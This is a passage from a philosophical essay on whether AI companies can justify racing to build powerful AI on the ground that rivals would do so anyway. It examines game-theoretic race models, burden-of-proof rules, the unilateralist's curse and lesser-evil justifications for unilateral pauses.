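The hardest case for the test is an industry in which every company gives the same excuse. Suppose three companies each tell the public that the other two would build dangerous AI anyway. No company makes its own premise true, since each is talking about the others. But all three premises are true only because of what the three companies do. If they spoke together, they would have to repeat the kidnapper's argument by saying, "We are all going to build dangerous AI, so you should let us."

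Cohen faced the same problem with the rich, because no single rich person's choices determine how hard the rich as a group will work. He compared such a person to a member of a large gang that has kidnapped a child. Each member could truthfully say that the gang would hold the child without him, but this wouldn't justify his taking part. He might be less responsible than a lone kidnapper, but he couldn't say the crime had nothing to do with him.

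A careful developer may have a better excuse than this. Suppose one kidnapper stays with the gang only because the others would let the child starve if he left. The parents might want him to stay, but they would also expect him to look for a way to free the child. They would stop believing him if every member of the gang told the same story, because if all of them were there to feed the child, none of them would let it starve.

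The public could therefore ask each AI company whether it would stop if the others did. If they all say yes and mean it, the claim that the others would carry on regardless is false, and the companies have a strong reason to accept a common rule. If one says no, it makes that claim true for the others and has to justify its answer. In practice a company might lie, or doubt the others' answers, so the question works best when inspectors can check who has stopped.

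Companies might instead say that each of them contributes too little to matter. Kagan (2011) describes the general problem, in which the results are bad if enough people do something, yet no one person's act seems to make a difference. Glover illustrated one version with a hundred bandits who raid a village of a hundred people. At first, each bandit steals one villager's bowl of beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit thinks he has done no harm, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

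This is a good answer when many companies each add a little to a shared danger. It is less helpful when the danger has a sharp threshold, as in an election, where one vote more or less usually changes nothing. If any of ten companies could cause the same catastrophe, the risk might barely fall if one of them stopped. They would still be jointly responsible for the catastrophe, but each could truthfully say that it couldn't prevent it alone.

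### Can a bad speaker be right?

The kidnapper is probably right that the parents should pay, and they would be foolish to refuse just because the advice came from him. So perhaps the interpersonal test reveals a fault in the speaker without showing that the conclusion is wrong. Crooked Timber (2009) similarly reads Cohen as showing that many people can't sincerely endorse a principle of justice that may still be true.

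Glover warned against the opposite mistake. We may admire someone who refuses to work on weapons whatever the consequences, but our admiration doesn't prove that refusing was right. If the refusal harms other people, the person who refused may have put their own moral purity ahead of those people's welfare.

Cohen insisted that he was testing the argument, not just the speaker. In his view, an argument that works only if some people never have to justify themselves can't be a justification among members of a community. This is a serious criticism of a society that relies on such arguments, but it doesn't show that the parents should keep their money.

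The objection is therefore correct about advice to other people. A government deciding whether to let a careful developer carry on should ask whether the developer's rivals would build something worse, and the answer doesn't depend on who raised the question.

But when speakers are deciding what to do themselves, the test also affects the conclusion. Cohen points out that only the poor can take it as given that the rich will work less, because the rich themselves decide whether to do so. A reckless rival is in the position of the rich, so the argument gives it no reason to continue, even if the premise is true.

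### When each developer thinks it is the safest

If several companies each sincerely believe they are the safest, each may race to finish first because it wants to protect the world from its rivals. Tan (2026) calls this "benevolent preemption" in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

In Tan's model, two players can each deploy an extremely powerful AI system. The first to deploy gets a prize worth V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If it isn't safe, both players lose D. Deploying costs I, and the second player gets no prize. The payoffs are:

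going first = πV − (1 − π)D − I

going second = −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however terrible the catastrophe would be. If a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, the advantage of going first becomes:

πₛV − I + D(πₛ − πᵣ)

Here πₛ is the chance that a company's own system is safe, and πᵣ is the chance that its rival's is. Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". Suppose D is 1,000, I is 10, and a company thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 70%. The premium is 100, so the company would rather go first even if its system had no commercial value. Doubling D would double the premium, so the companies that most fear a catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry.

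Tan suggests sharing the prize so that the loser has less to fear. This works in the model when both players think they are equally safe, but it doesn't remove the saviour premium. A company that races because it thinks its rival is dangerous will keep racing even if it is promised half the profits.

The model assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys at the same moment, so waiting never gives safety research more time. Since this amounts to assuming that others will build it anyway, the model can't be evidence for that claim. It does show that fear of a catastrophe can speed up a race between players who believe the claim.

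An invented example shows how this can defeat both companies' purposes. Two companies care only about preventing a catastrophe, and only the one that finishes first can cause it. Each can go slowly or race. If they choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of finishing first, but if only one races, it has a 90% chance. Each company thinks its own system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it goes slowly and 20% if it races. It thinks the figures for its rival are 40% and 60%. Each company therefore sees the total risk like this:

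| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company goes slowly** | 25% | 55% |
| **Company races** | 22% | 40% |

Each company thinks it can lower the risk by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race, and each now believes the risk is 40%, when it would have been 25% if both had gone slowly.

The two companies can't both be right about each other and about themselves. But racing increases the actual risk whoever is right:

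| | Both go slowly | Both race |
|---|---|---|
| Each company is right about itself | 10% | 20% |
| One company is right about both | 25% | 40% |
| Each company is right about its rival | 40% | 60% |

If each company had thought its rival was as safe as itself, neither would have raced. But once a race has begun, a small difference of opinion can keep it going. Suppose each company estimates the risk from its rival's system at 12% if the rival goes slowly and 24% if it races, only slightly above the figures for its own system. Neither would start a race, because racing alone would raise the risk from 11% to about 19%. But if one did start, the other would estimate the risk at 22.6% if it went slowly and 22% if it raced, so it would race too. The company that started the race could then point to its rival's speed as a reason not to slow down.

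Racing may also make a careful company less careful, which would weaken the case for backing it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that superintelligence is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety, so developers who ignore safety may finish first. To beat them, a careful company may have to give up some of its precautions.

Independent tests of both companies' systems could help, since at least one company has a mistaken view of their relative safety. But the companies in the example don't need to agree about who is safer to stop racing. Each believes that a rule requiring both to go slowly would reduce the risk from 40% to 25%, even though it believes its rival's system would be four times as dangerous as its own. If a company in this position opposes such a rule, it must either care about something besides the risk or doubt that its rival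 would obey.

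## Who bears the burden of proof when the effects are unknown

In the two-developer example, the companies could quantify each other's safety, and whether restraint raised or lowered total risk depended on a few percentage points in the danger of the rival's system. In practice, developers and their critics can rarely show which effect restraint would have. Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem makes this the normal case, since no general rule gives even the direction of the effect while other conditions remain unmet.

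Policymakers have to make decisions even when they don't know the effects. In a criminal court, the defendant goes free if the evidence is inconclusive. Economists have argued since the 1970s about what the equivalent rule for governments should be, and their two answers resemble the two sides of the dispute about AI.

### Keep the ideal rule or leave things alone?

Ng (2017), in *Towards a Theory of Third‐Best*, a reissue of an article from 1977, argued that second-best rules are too complicated to be worth following once one counts the cost of information and administration. What a government should do instead depends on how much it knows:

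- Under informational poverty, it can't tell whether problems elsewhere in the economy are a reason to go above the first-best rule or below it.
- Under informational scarcity, it has some idea of the direction and the distance, but an imperfect one.
- Under informational abundance, it knows everything at negligible cost and can achieve the second best.

Ng argues that a government in informational poverty should follow the first-best rule. Suppose the ideal petrol tax would be 10 cents if the rest of the economy worked perfectly. It doesn't, so the best tax is either 8 or 12 cents, and nobody knows which. Suppose also that the harm from a wrong tax is the square of the error. A tax of 10 cents does 4 units of harm in either case. A tax of 11 does 1 unit if the best tax is 12 and 9 units if it is 8, for an average of 5. Any tax above or below 10 does more harm on average than 10 does. The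 argument assumes only that each further step away from the best setting does more harm than the last.

Lipsey accepted Ng's arithmetic but not his starting point. He points out in *Generality Versus Context Specificity* that no real government begins with an ideal economy in which one thing has just gone wrong. Suppose the petrol tax is 5 cents and nobody knows whether it should be higher or lower. By Ng's reasoning, a small change in either direction does more harm than good on average, so the government should leave the tax at 5 cents. On this view, a government that does not know the effects of a change should keep the status quo, whatever it is.

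Lipsey and Ng edited a journal symposium on their dispute but never fully settled it. In *Concluding Comments to the Debate*, they agree that both theories are formally correct but disagree about whether Ng's rule applies where nobody is following the first-best rule yet. The petrol example shows why they disagree. If the best tax is equally likely to be 8 or 12, raising the tax from 5 to 10 cuts the average harm from 29 to 4. If the best tax is equally likely to be 3 or 7, the same increase raises the average harm from 4 to 29. Whether Ng's rule applies therefore depends on whether the ideal rule is still a good guess at the best setting when other things have gone wrong, and we can't establish that just from not knowing the effects.

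For an AI developer, the ideal rule is full restraint and the status quo is roughly full speed. Ng's argument seems to support a pause and Lipsey's to support carrying on, but neither transfers well, because both depend on not knowing which way to move. Here the direction is known, because full restraint and full speed are the two ends of the range, and any correction to one must move towards the other. Suppose the best amount of restraint is equally likely to be none or full, and harm again grows with the square of the error. Restraint halfway between the two then does half as much harm on average as either extreme.

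That result depends on the shape of the damage curve. Lipsey notes that a rising tax on peanuts can't do ever more damage, because eventually people stop buying peanuts and raising the tax further changes nothing. In one of his calculations, the damage starts to level off at a tax of about 106%. An AI developer could reach a similar point once it had lost its whole lead. Further restraint would then give its rivals no further advantage, and a half-measure that lost the lead without making the developer's system safe could be the worst choice.

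### Judging each case

Lipsey's preference for the status quo covers only cases of real ignorance. Ng thought Lipsey would refuse to tax a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours. Lipsey (2017), in *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, replies that this isn't a case of informational poverty, because everyone knows the smoke should decrease. He would tax the factory without first working out the effects on the whole economy. He and Lancaster meant their theorem only as a warning against using first-best rules to guide single policies, and never meant that a government should do nothing until it has found the second-best optimum.

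Lipsey tells economists to stop asking what would maximise everyone's welfare and ask narrower questions whose answers they can check against what happens, such as which scheme would cut a pollutant by a given amount at the least cost. He also wants them to combine formal models with evidence and a good deal of judgement, and to watch for side effects in apparently unrelated places. He keeps a presumption against departing from competitive markets without persuasive reasons, because they have worked better than any known alternative. That presumption comes from experience, and no comparable experience exists with a race to build AI that could escape human control.

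The economist Richard Wagner would go further and drop second-best theory from such debates. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, his article in the Cato Journal, describes the theory as filling "imaginary economic boxes", an image he takes from a 1922 complaint by J. H. Clapham. He thinks the theory suits blackboard demonstrations, whereas public questions need reasoning that is plausible rather than conclusive. His objection is fair against any company that cites the theorem as evidence about its rivals, and equally fair against anyone who treats the invented figures for the two developers as a forecast. But it doesn't show that a lone pause must help because a universal one would, an inference the example of the two pills disproved without any economics.

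### Three defaults and one set of numbers

People who disagree about a lone pause often agree that its effects are unclear. They disagree about what follows from that.

Some hold that a developer should restrain itself unless it can show that restraint would do harm. They argue that the developer creates the hazard, and that people who create hazards normally have to show that the risk is acceptable, as a drug company does before it sells a new drug. Others hold that a developer should continue unless somebody can show that restraint would help, because restraint has definite drawbacks, including delays to useful products, while its benefits depend on what competitors will do, which can only be guessed. A third group rejects any default and would have the developer estimate the chances as well as it can, then choose the option with the lowest expected risk. They object that a burden of proof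 disregards evidence that falls short of proof, such as evidence of a 45% chance of harm.

These positions can lead to different decisions from the same facts. The table below uses invented numbers for a case where nobody knows whether rivals would gain a little or a lot from a developer's restraint. The figures in brackets are regrets, meaning the extra risk from a choice compared with the best choice in that column.

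| | Risk if rivals gain a little | Risk if rivals gain a lot | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 30% (16) | 30% (0) | 16 |
| Partial restraint | 22% (8) | 34% (4) | 8 |
| Full restraint | 14% (0) | 44% (14) | 14 |

While the effects of restraint are unknown, a developer will choose full restraint if it must hold back until it proves that restraint does harm, and will carry on if it may continue until somebody proves that restraint is beneficial. For a developer that minimises expected risk, the choice depends on the probability that rivals would gain a lot from its restraint. Full restraint is best below 44%, partial restraint between 44% and 67%, and carrying on above 67%.

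Minimax regret is a rule for people who can't estimate the probability. It recommends the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is partial restraint. The rule is less neutral than it looks, because its recommendation depends heavily on which scenarios people put in the table, and they can add one without claiming that it is likely. Suppose somebody adds a third column, in which the risk is still 30% if the developer carries on, but rivals gain so much from restraint that it is 48% under partial restraint and 60% under full restraint. The largest regrets are now 16 for carrying on, 18 for partial restraint and 30 for full restraint, so the rule recommends carrying on.

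The forum post *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* compares the worst regret of a country that pauses with that of a country that cheats. The country that pauses could find that a rival has secretly broken the agreement and gained permanent control, while the country that cheats could be caught and punished. Because the punishment is much the smaller regret, the post concludes that pausing is irrational however dangerous superintelligence may be. A commenter replied that the AI itself might win, in which case the cheating country would also lose everything, so cheating has an enormous worst regret too. The author granted that victory would then be a gamble rather than a clear reward, but still thought a pause would fail because nobody could verify it.

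### When expected value gives no answer

Acting on expected value seems to avoid such manipulation, but it requires probabilities. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that people are almost entirely clueless about the consequences of their actions. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves distinguishes a harmless version of this problem from a serious one.

Greaves gives the harmless example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays both people slightly, which alters other people's journeys and eventually which children some of them conceive. Everything those children do is a consequence of the help. These effects don't fade with time, and Greaves shows that they don't reliably cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, their total is about 80 units away from zero on average, which could easily exceed the good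 done to the old lady.

Yet the helper has no more reason to expect a good result from these hidden effects than a bad one, so they add nothing to the expected value of helping. Lenman objected that this argument treats possibilities as equally likely whenever the evidence doesn't distinguish them, which can produce contradictions. For example, the chance that an unknown book is red could be one half, because it is either red or not, or one tenth, because there are ten colours. Greaves thinks a restricted version of the principle survives this objection and applies to the case of the old lady.

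The serious version arises when there are specific reasons to expect effects in both directions and the reasons don't mirror each other. If a developer pauses, for example, its rivals might catch up, hire its staff or win its customers. They might also slow down out of relief or alarm, or have less to copy. The chances of a good and a bad effect aren't equal just because there are arguments for both. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

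Suppose well-informed people's estimates of the probability that rivals would gain a lot range from 30% to 70%. Using the table, some of them would maximize expected value through full restraint, others through partial restraint and the rest by carrying on. The developer could pick a number in the middle, but choosing that number would amount to choosing a default. The burden of proof has to be assigned on other grounds.

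### What should shift the burden

One such consideration is the difference between imposing a risk and failing to prevent one. In the two-developer example, full restraint raised total risk slightly but almost eliminated the risk from the careful developer's own system. Someone who thinks imposing a risk is worse than failing to prevent an equal one may therefore still prefer full restraint. Full restraint is better than none if an imposed risk counts just over 1.11 times as much as an unprevented one, and better than the best partial restraint if it counts about 1.67 times as much. This supports a default of restraint, though people who might die in a catastrophe may not care whose system causes it.

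The developer's financial interest also matters, because it makes some of the developer's statements very weak evidence. Suppose a company would call a pause harmful 95% of the time when a pause would be harmful, and 80% of the time when it wouldn't. An outsider who thought harm was 50% likely should raise that estimate to only 54% after hearing the company's claim, but lower it to 20% if the company admitted that a pause wouldn't be harmful. Financial interest doesn't prove the company wrong, and its rivals have an interest too, since they would gain if it stopped. But the company also holds much of the evidence needed to check its claim, which is a reason to make it produce that evidence, whether or not people think it should pause in the meantime.

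Irreversibility usually favours caution, because a company can end a pause whenever it likes but a loss of control over AI could be permanent. However, a company that pauses may be unable to win back its lead, and if finishing first decides the outcome, that loss could be permanent too. A company that is six months ahead can pause for six weeks and still resume in the lead, but it can't do so after a two-year pause. Irreversibility therefore supports a default of restraint for short pauses and weakens it for pauses that outlast the lead.

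Delay does harm even if no rival exists, because people wait longer for new medicines and other benefits. Suppose an AI system would save a million lives a year. A six-week delay would then lead to about 115,000 deaths that the system would have prevented. That is about 0.0014% of the world's eight billion people, so the delay would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.0014 percentage points. If the delay raised that chance by 0.0014 percentage points, the expected harm would double. The harm from waiting would therefore determine whether to delay only if the delay had almost no effect on catastrophic risk. That harm is still a reason not to treat restraint as harmless, and it counts against long pauses in which nobody learns anything.

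These considerations suggest that the burden of proof should depend on the size of the step. A developer with a comfortable lead should have to justify refusing a short pause, since it would lose little and could resume later. Someone who demands a pause longer than the lead should have to explain why it wouldn't put a less careful company in front. Proof beyond doubt would not be a sensible standard in either case. Using the numbers in the table, a developer that wants to continue would have to show that rivals were more than 67% likely to gain a lot. A developer that showed a 60% likelihood would have justified rejecting full restraint, but not partial restraint.

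### Which choice is unilateral?

People who act alone on a mistaken belief can impose the results on everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom could take a step that affects the rest. If each acts on its own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is good. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction may well have paid too much because everybody else thought the item was worth less.

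Suppose a system is too dangerous to build, and each of five companies able to build it has an independent 20% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. The chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity that would discourage such solo action. An online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede the historical record doesn't clearly support the principle.

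The unilateralist's curse applies to companies that build, even when all of them are building, although the phrase "unilateral restraint" suggests that it applies to the one that stops. One company can build a dangerous system without the others, while a general halt needs all of them. If a halt were a mistake and each of the five companies independently had a 20% chance of wrongly favouring it, all five would do so only 0.03% of the time.

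A leader's decision to stop is an exception to the unilateralist's curse. The curse makes mistakes more likely when many agents could each take the same step, but only the leader can give up first place. The leader can still make a serious mistake without anyone's consent, because stopping may give first place to a reckless rival.

In any case, a company can't settle whether to slow down by conforming to the others, because they are carrying on even though the four biggest AI companies have all endorsed a slower pace.

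### Committing before anyone knows

A regulator may also not know the effects of its rules, and sometimes has to act anyway. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan imagines a regulator that promises to keep the monthly hazard below about 4.9%. It also promises to delay no stage of AI development by more than 12 months, so that a rival country can't overtake. The regulator has to choose its rules before learning how productive safety research is.

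In the scenario, the final model without any protection is about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If all the developer's compute goes to safety and research is as productive as the scenario assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The developer has 30 months, the 18 that development would take at full speed plus the 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, 30 months isn't enough, and no rule can satisfy both the danger ceiling and the limit on delay.

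If the regulator can rule out any productivity below 0.69, one policy is sure to work. The developer spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late and uses all its spare compute for safety. At a productivity of 0.69, this lowers the risk of catastrophe to 8%, but customers get nothing until month 30 and lose 13% of the value of five years of service. If the regulator can rule out anything below the assumed productivity, another version of the policy reduces that loss to 4.1%. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results do not settle the question.

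If safety research is less productive than expected, the type of rule determines whether the result is more delay or more danger. A ceiling limits the danger but lets development fall behind schedule. In Gan's simulations, when safety research is half as productive as assumed, the ceiling uses up 25 months of lead, far more than the leader has. A rule that fixes how much compute goes to each kind of research keeps development on schedule but lets the danger vary. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule of this kind that slows development can increase the chance of catastrophe, by 5.4 percentage points in one case. So even without knowing how productive safety research is, a regulator chooses whether the public bears that uncertainty as a greater danger from the developer's own system or as a greater chance of losing the lead.

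The thresholds, like the rest of Gan's scenario, are only illustrative. The more useful result is that evidence about one number can make an impossible promise feasible, and better evidence makes the promise easier to keep. AI developers do much of the research that could provide this evidence.

### What a developer should have to show

*The Epistemology of Second Best* argues that partial knowledge can lead people further from the right answer than less knowledge would. For example, a regulator who knows that a rival is two months behind, but not that the rival is just as careful as the leader, might let the leader continue. A developer that wants to continue on the grounds that restraint would do harm should therefore provide several kinds of evidence together.

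A developer should say how many months rivals would need to catch up if it stopped. This may differ from how far behind they are now, as in Gan's two-country scenario. The developer could base its estimate on rivals' compute, how soon they matched its earlier models, and how much they seem to learn from it. It should give a range and say how long a pause would fit within the shortest estimate.

The developer should also compare its rivals' precautions with its own. A company can easily claim that its rivals are less careful, and the claim makes it look good, so independent evaluators should run the same tests on everyone's systems wherever they can get access. Where they can't, the developer should state its assumptions. It also has to report how dangerous its own system is, because restraint achieves the most when that danger is high.

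The developer should then forecast, with probabilities, whether each rival would speed up, carry on or slow down in response, and record the forecast in advance. It should also say whether anyone has asked the rivals. Anthropic's six-week delay offers a chance to do this with little effort. If the company had recorded what it expected its rivals to do by January, outsiders could later compare the forecast with what they did. One delay would prove little, since rivals' plans change for many reasons, but a company whose forecasts were repeatedly wrong in the direction that suited it would deserve less trust. Some of this evidence would help competitors, so a developer might give it to evaluators in confidence and publish only the evaluators' conclusions.

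The case for continuing needs a review date. Lipsey was willing to accept tariffs that protect a new industry if they were carefully designed and had an end date, since temporary exceptions otherwise tend to become permanent. Leads, precautions and rivals' intentions can all change within months. The review should come early enough that the developer could still pause without losing its lead. Permission to continue should lapse then unless the developer makes its case again with new evidence.

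## When a departure from full restraint is justified

Suppose a developer has produced this evidence and convinced outsiders that a full pause by that developer alone would increase total risk. Under step 4 of the argument, the developer may then depart from what full compliance would require. But step 4 does not establish how far it may depart, and a developer that has ruled out only a full pause has many options besides racing.

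In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher at Anthropic writing only for himself, distinguishes two ways a developer can hold back alone. It burns a lead when it uses the lead to slow down and work on safety without falling behind. It drops out of the race when it slows down or stops even though it will fall behind. Even if a company shows that dropping out would do harm, that is no reason not to burn whatever lead it has.

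A developer with no lead to lose can still match its rivals' speed instead of trying to beat it. It can also move staff and computing power to safety research and publish the findings, or finish a model and keep it from customers during further tests. Delaying release this way gives up revenue but little technical progress, though it doesn't protect anyone from accidents inside the company.

A conditional pledge requires even less sacrifice. A company that promises to pause if its rivals do gives up nothing while they carry on, so the argument that lone restraint helps rivals doesn't apply. But if two companies each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can keep their promises without ever stopping. It would be better for each to promise to pause on 1 March if the other has made the same promise, and admitted inspectors, by 1 February.

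The developer therefore has to argue against each of these measures separately. In the two-developer example, full restraint raised total risk but partial restraint lowered it.

### Steps towards a common rule

The choice that lowers risk most this year may make it harder to agree on a common rule next year. This is the transition problem of working out which steps lead from an unjust or unsafe present towards the ideal, and which of those steps are permissible.

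The philosopher A. John Simmons developed an answer from Rawls's work in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). According to Hendrix (2010), in *Where Should We Expect Social Change in Non-Ideal Theory?*, Simmons holds that a policy for an unjust society should meet four standards:

- It is morally permissible, so it doesn't infringe anyone's legitimate moral interests too deeply.
- It is politically possible, so there is some hope of putting it into practice.
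- It is likely to be effective in moving society in the right direction.
- It deals with more serious injustices before less serious ones.

To judge whether a policy is possible and effective, Simmons asks whether it could work as part of a strategy for ending all of a society's injustices, not just whether it would reduce the injustice at hand. So the right policy may be one that does less good now but keeps open a path to something better, if the policy with the best short-term results would permanently block that path.

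A lone pause could be right for this reason even if it made the next year more dangerous. It might, for example, alarm governments into imposing a common rule. But a pause isn't politically possible if investors would replace the management and end it within a week, and it isn't likely to be effective if nobody outside the company takes it seriously.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, gave a similar answer when an interviewer asked when he would stop if he ran an AI company. He said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If nobody could tell what it wanted, his decision would depend on what a pause could accomplish, so he would ask people who understand politics and the other companies whether an announcement would lead to regulation and further pauses or only to ridicule. A comment on Carlsmith's blog post *Leaving Open Philanthropy,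 going to Anthropic* (2025) quotes the interview.

Simmons's standards can also favour continued development. Governments may listen more to a leading company than to one that has dropped out, and a company with the most advanced models can show lawmakers what those models do. But this influence is useful only if the company uses it, and continuing may weaken its will to do so, because as a company grows, more people have more to lose from a decision to stop. Carlsmith acknowledged in the comments on the same blog post that employees with shares could lose a lot of money if their company dropped out of the race. He decided to accept shares for the time being, but to keep reconsidering.

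A developer that continues for the sake of influence should therefore state which rule it wants to bring about and the date by which it expects progress. If that date passes without progress, it needs a different reason to continue.

Hendrix doubts that people can usually predict which reforms lead to an ideal society. He suggests they may do best to start with injustices they already know how to reduce. AI developers also know of measures that would help on almost any path, such as protecting their models from theft. They can take these measures without working out the whole route to a common rule.

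### Getting worse before getting better

The philosopher Gerald Gaus compared the search for justice to crossing a mountain range, where height represents how just a society is and the highest peak is the ideal. A climber on a lower peak has to descend before climbing the highest one. In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), Gaus argued that reformers often face what he called "The Choice" between making a fairly certain improvement nearby and pursuing a distant ideal.

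Gaus (2018) later illustrated this with a society that has to make decisions about public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. It can leave each decision to the market, to officials or to a vote. The scores for justice are those of an imaginary socialist who wants votes on everything except private goods:

| | Public goods | Private goods | Incomes | Jobs | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Officials | Market | Market | Market | 50 |
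| Step towards the ideal | Vote | Market | Market | Market | 40 |
| Step away from the ideal | Officials | Market | Officials | Market | 60 |
| Ideal | Vote | Market | Vote | Vote | 100 |

Voting on public goods brings the society closer to the ideal, but the rich may dominate the vote while the market still sets incomes. Letting officials set incomes moves the society further from self-government but may distribute money more fairly. This case is another exception to the approximation claim.

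The scores alone don't determine which step to take. Suppose the step towards the ideal has a probability p of eventually leading there, and otherwise leaves the society at 40. Its expected score is 40 + 60p, which is above 60 only if p is more than a third. If the other step also leaves a 10% chance of reaching the ideal, its expected score is 64, and p has to be more than 40%. (This ignores how long the society would spend at each level.)

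In the two-developer example, the step down to 40 corresponds to a lone pause that raises total risk, and the step up to 60 corresponds to continued development with better safeguards. The step down was worth taking if the rival had more than about a 20% chance of following.

Gaus's main worry is that people know least about the arrangements furthest from their own. Nobody has lived in the socialist's ideal society, so its score of 100 is a guess. He expects people to revise their view of an ideal as they get closer to it, and they may find they have been heading the wrong way. This uncertainty favours steps a developer can reverse and learn from, such as a short pause that shows how rivals and governments respond.

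### What a common rule might cost

A common rule on AI may also look worse when examined in detail. Carlsmith favours serious efforts to restrain AI development, but he thinks some forms of restraint could do more harm than good.

Carlsmith's greatest concern is that restraint could concentrate power. An international rule would have to cover research as well as data centres, because better algorithms reduce the computing power that a dangerous system needs. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years. Detecting secret research worldwide might require surveillance that is itself frightening.

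Somebody would also have to decide when development could resume. Inspectors would need to see a developer's secrets to judge whether its next system was safe, and rival countries would expect each other's inspectors to leak them. Countries might solve this problem by merging their projects, or a single dominant country might impose the rule on the others, but either could concentrate too much power.

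A company that drops out alone doesn't concentrate power in this way, but it may give authoritarian states an advantage. National regulation worries Carlsmith less than an international regime, since a regulator needn't develop AI itself, just as an aviation regulator can approve aircraft without building any. A developer that wants a common rule might therefore start by seeking one in its own country, although foreign rivals would limit its effect.

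Even a perfectly enforced pause would delay the benefits of safe AI. Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75% of people die each year, and that the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity's future) from causes other than AI is about 0.1%. Assuming safe superintelligence would eliminate both dangers, he calculates that another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight future generations get.

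Suppose a pause would reduce that risk by 5 points in its first year, 2 in its second, 0.5 in its third and 0.05 in its fourth. The first two years would be worthwhile by either of Carlsmith's figures. The third would be worthwhile for someone concerned mainly with humanity's long-term survival, but not for someone concerned only with people alive today. The fourth would not be worthwhile for either of them. The calculation depends on how fast the risk is falling, so even a high remaining risk doesn't justify a further delay that would barely reduce it.

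Carlsmith thinks that a wiser and better-coordinated civilisation would probably delay superintelligence by several years. He objects to demands for something like a formal proof of safety before development resumes, because waiting for one could be more dangerous than going ahead. On this view, full restraint means pausing for as long as the pause keeps making people sufficiently safer.

### Is a lower total risk enough?

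So far, the comparison has mostly concerned outcomes, but Simmons's first standard is that a policy must be permissible. Many people think it is wrong to put others in grave danger without their consent, even if somebody else would put them in greater danger.

Carlsmith takes this view seriously. When he joined Anthropic, he wrote that the technology AI companies are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. In his later essay, one reason he lists for dropping out is that a developer may refuse to be the one that destroys humanity, even if someone else will do it anyway.

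Imagine a gunman who is about to spin the cylinder of a six-chamber revolver holding two bullets and fire once at a sleeping man. He agrees to leave if a bystander does the same with one bullet in the revolver instead. This would reduce the man's risk of being shot from one in three to one in six. But the man has a right not to be shot at, and he hasn't agreed to any of this. Some people would say that the bystander must refuse, because the gunman alone is responsible for his own actions.

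The usual reply is that the bystander would be choosing the lesser evil. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer (2022) explain in *Lesser-Evil Justifications* that a person has a lesser-evil justification for acting against someone's rights if doing so prevents enough harm relative to the strength of those rights. The standard example is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a pedestrian diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Most philosophers who believe in such rights think the pedestrian may divert it.

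In *Justifying Harm*, Rodin (2011) compares the lesser-evil justification with one based on liability, which applies when people have lost some of their protection against harm, for example by attacking someone. Most people at risk from an AI system have done nothing of the kind, so a developer that endangers them has to justify doing so as the lesser evil.

In one respect, the developer has a better case than the pedestrian. The person on the side track dies for the sake of others, whereas the careful developer and its rival both put everyone at risk, so each person may be safer if total risk falls. Doctors reason similarly when they operate on an unconscious patient who would probably agree, but they do so because they can't ask the patient. A developer can ask the public, and a company that opposes every law or vote on the matter can't claim that people would have agreed.

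Harm prevented must also be large enough compared with the harm done. The two-developer example shows how much risk the careful developer adds, and how much of its rival's risk it prevents, by holding back less:

| Change | Risk the developer adds | Risk from the rival it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| From full restraint to the best partial restraint | 12 points | 20 points |
| From the best partial restraint to none | 19.5 points | 15 points |

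A lesser-evil justification might cover the first change but not the second, which adds more risk than it prevents. Even the first is open to dispute, because there is no agreed ratio of harm prevented to harm caused at which an act becomes justified. The developer prevents five points of risk for every three it adds, while the pedestrian saves five people for every one who dies. Someone who thinks the right not to be endangered is very strong could accept diverting the trolley and still reject partial restraint in favour of a full pause.

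Courts face a similar problem when a law limits a basic right. Kirk (2024), in a paper on the website of the Supreme Court of New South Wales, describes a test, which originated in Germany, that asks whether the law is a suitable way to achieve its purpose, whether any less restrictive way exists, and whether the burden is excessive. These questions are close to the conditions that philosophers usually attach to lesser-evil justifications, and a developer can ask them about its own plans:

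- **Does continuing reduce the danger?** The developer has to explain how. If the bystander fires and the gunman then fires too, the bystander has only made things worse.
- **Is it necessary?** If the bystander can wake the sleeping man, or secretly take the bullet out of the second revolver, firing a loaded one is unjustified. A developer likewise can't justify a risk that it could remove without helping its rivals.
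- **Is it proportionate?** The risk prevented has to exceed the risk imposed by enough to outweigh people's right not to be endangered.

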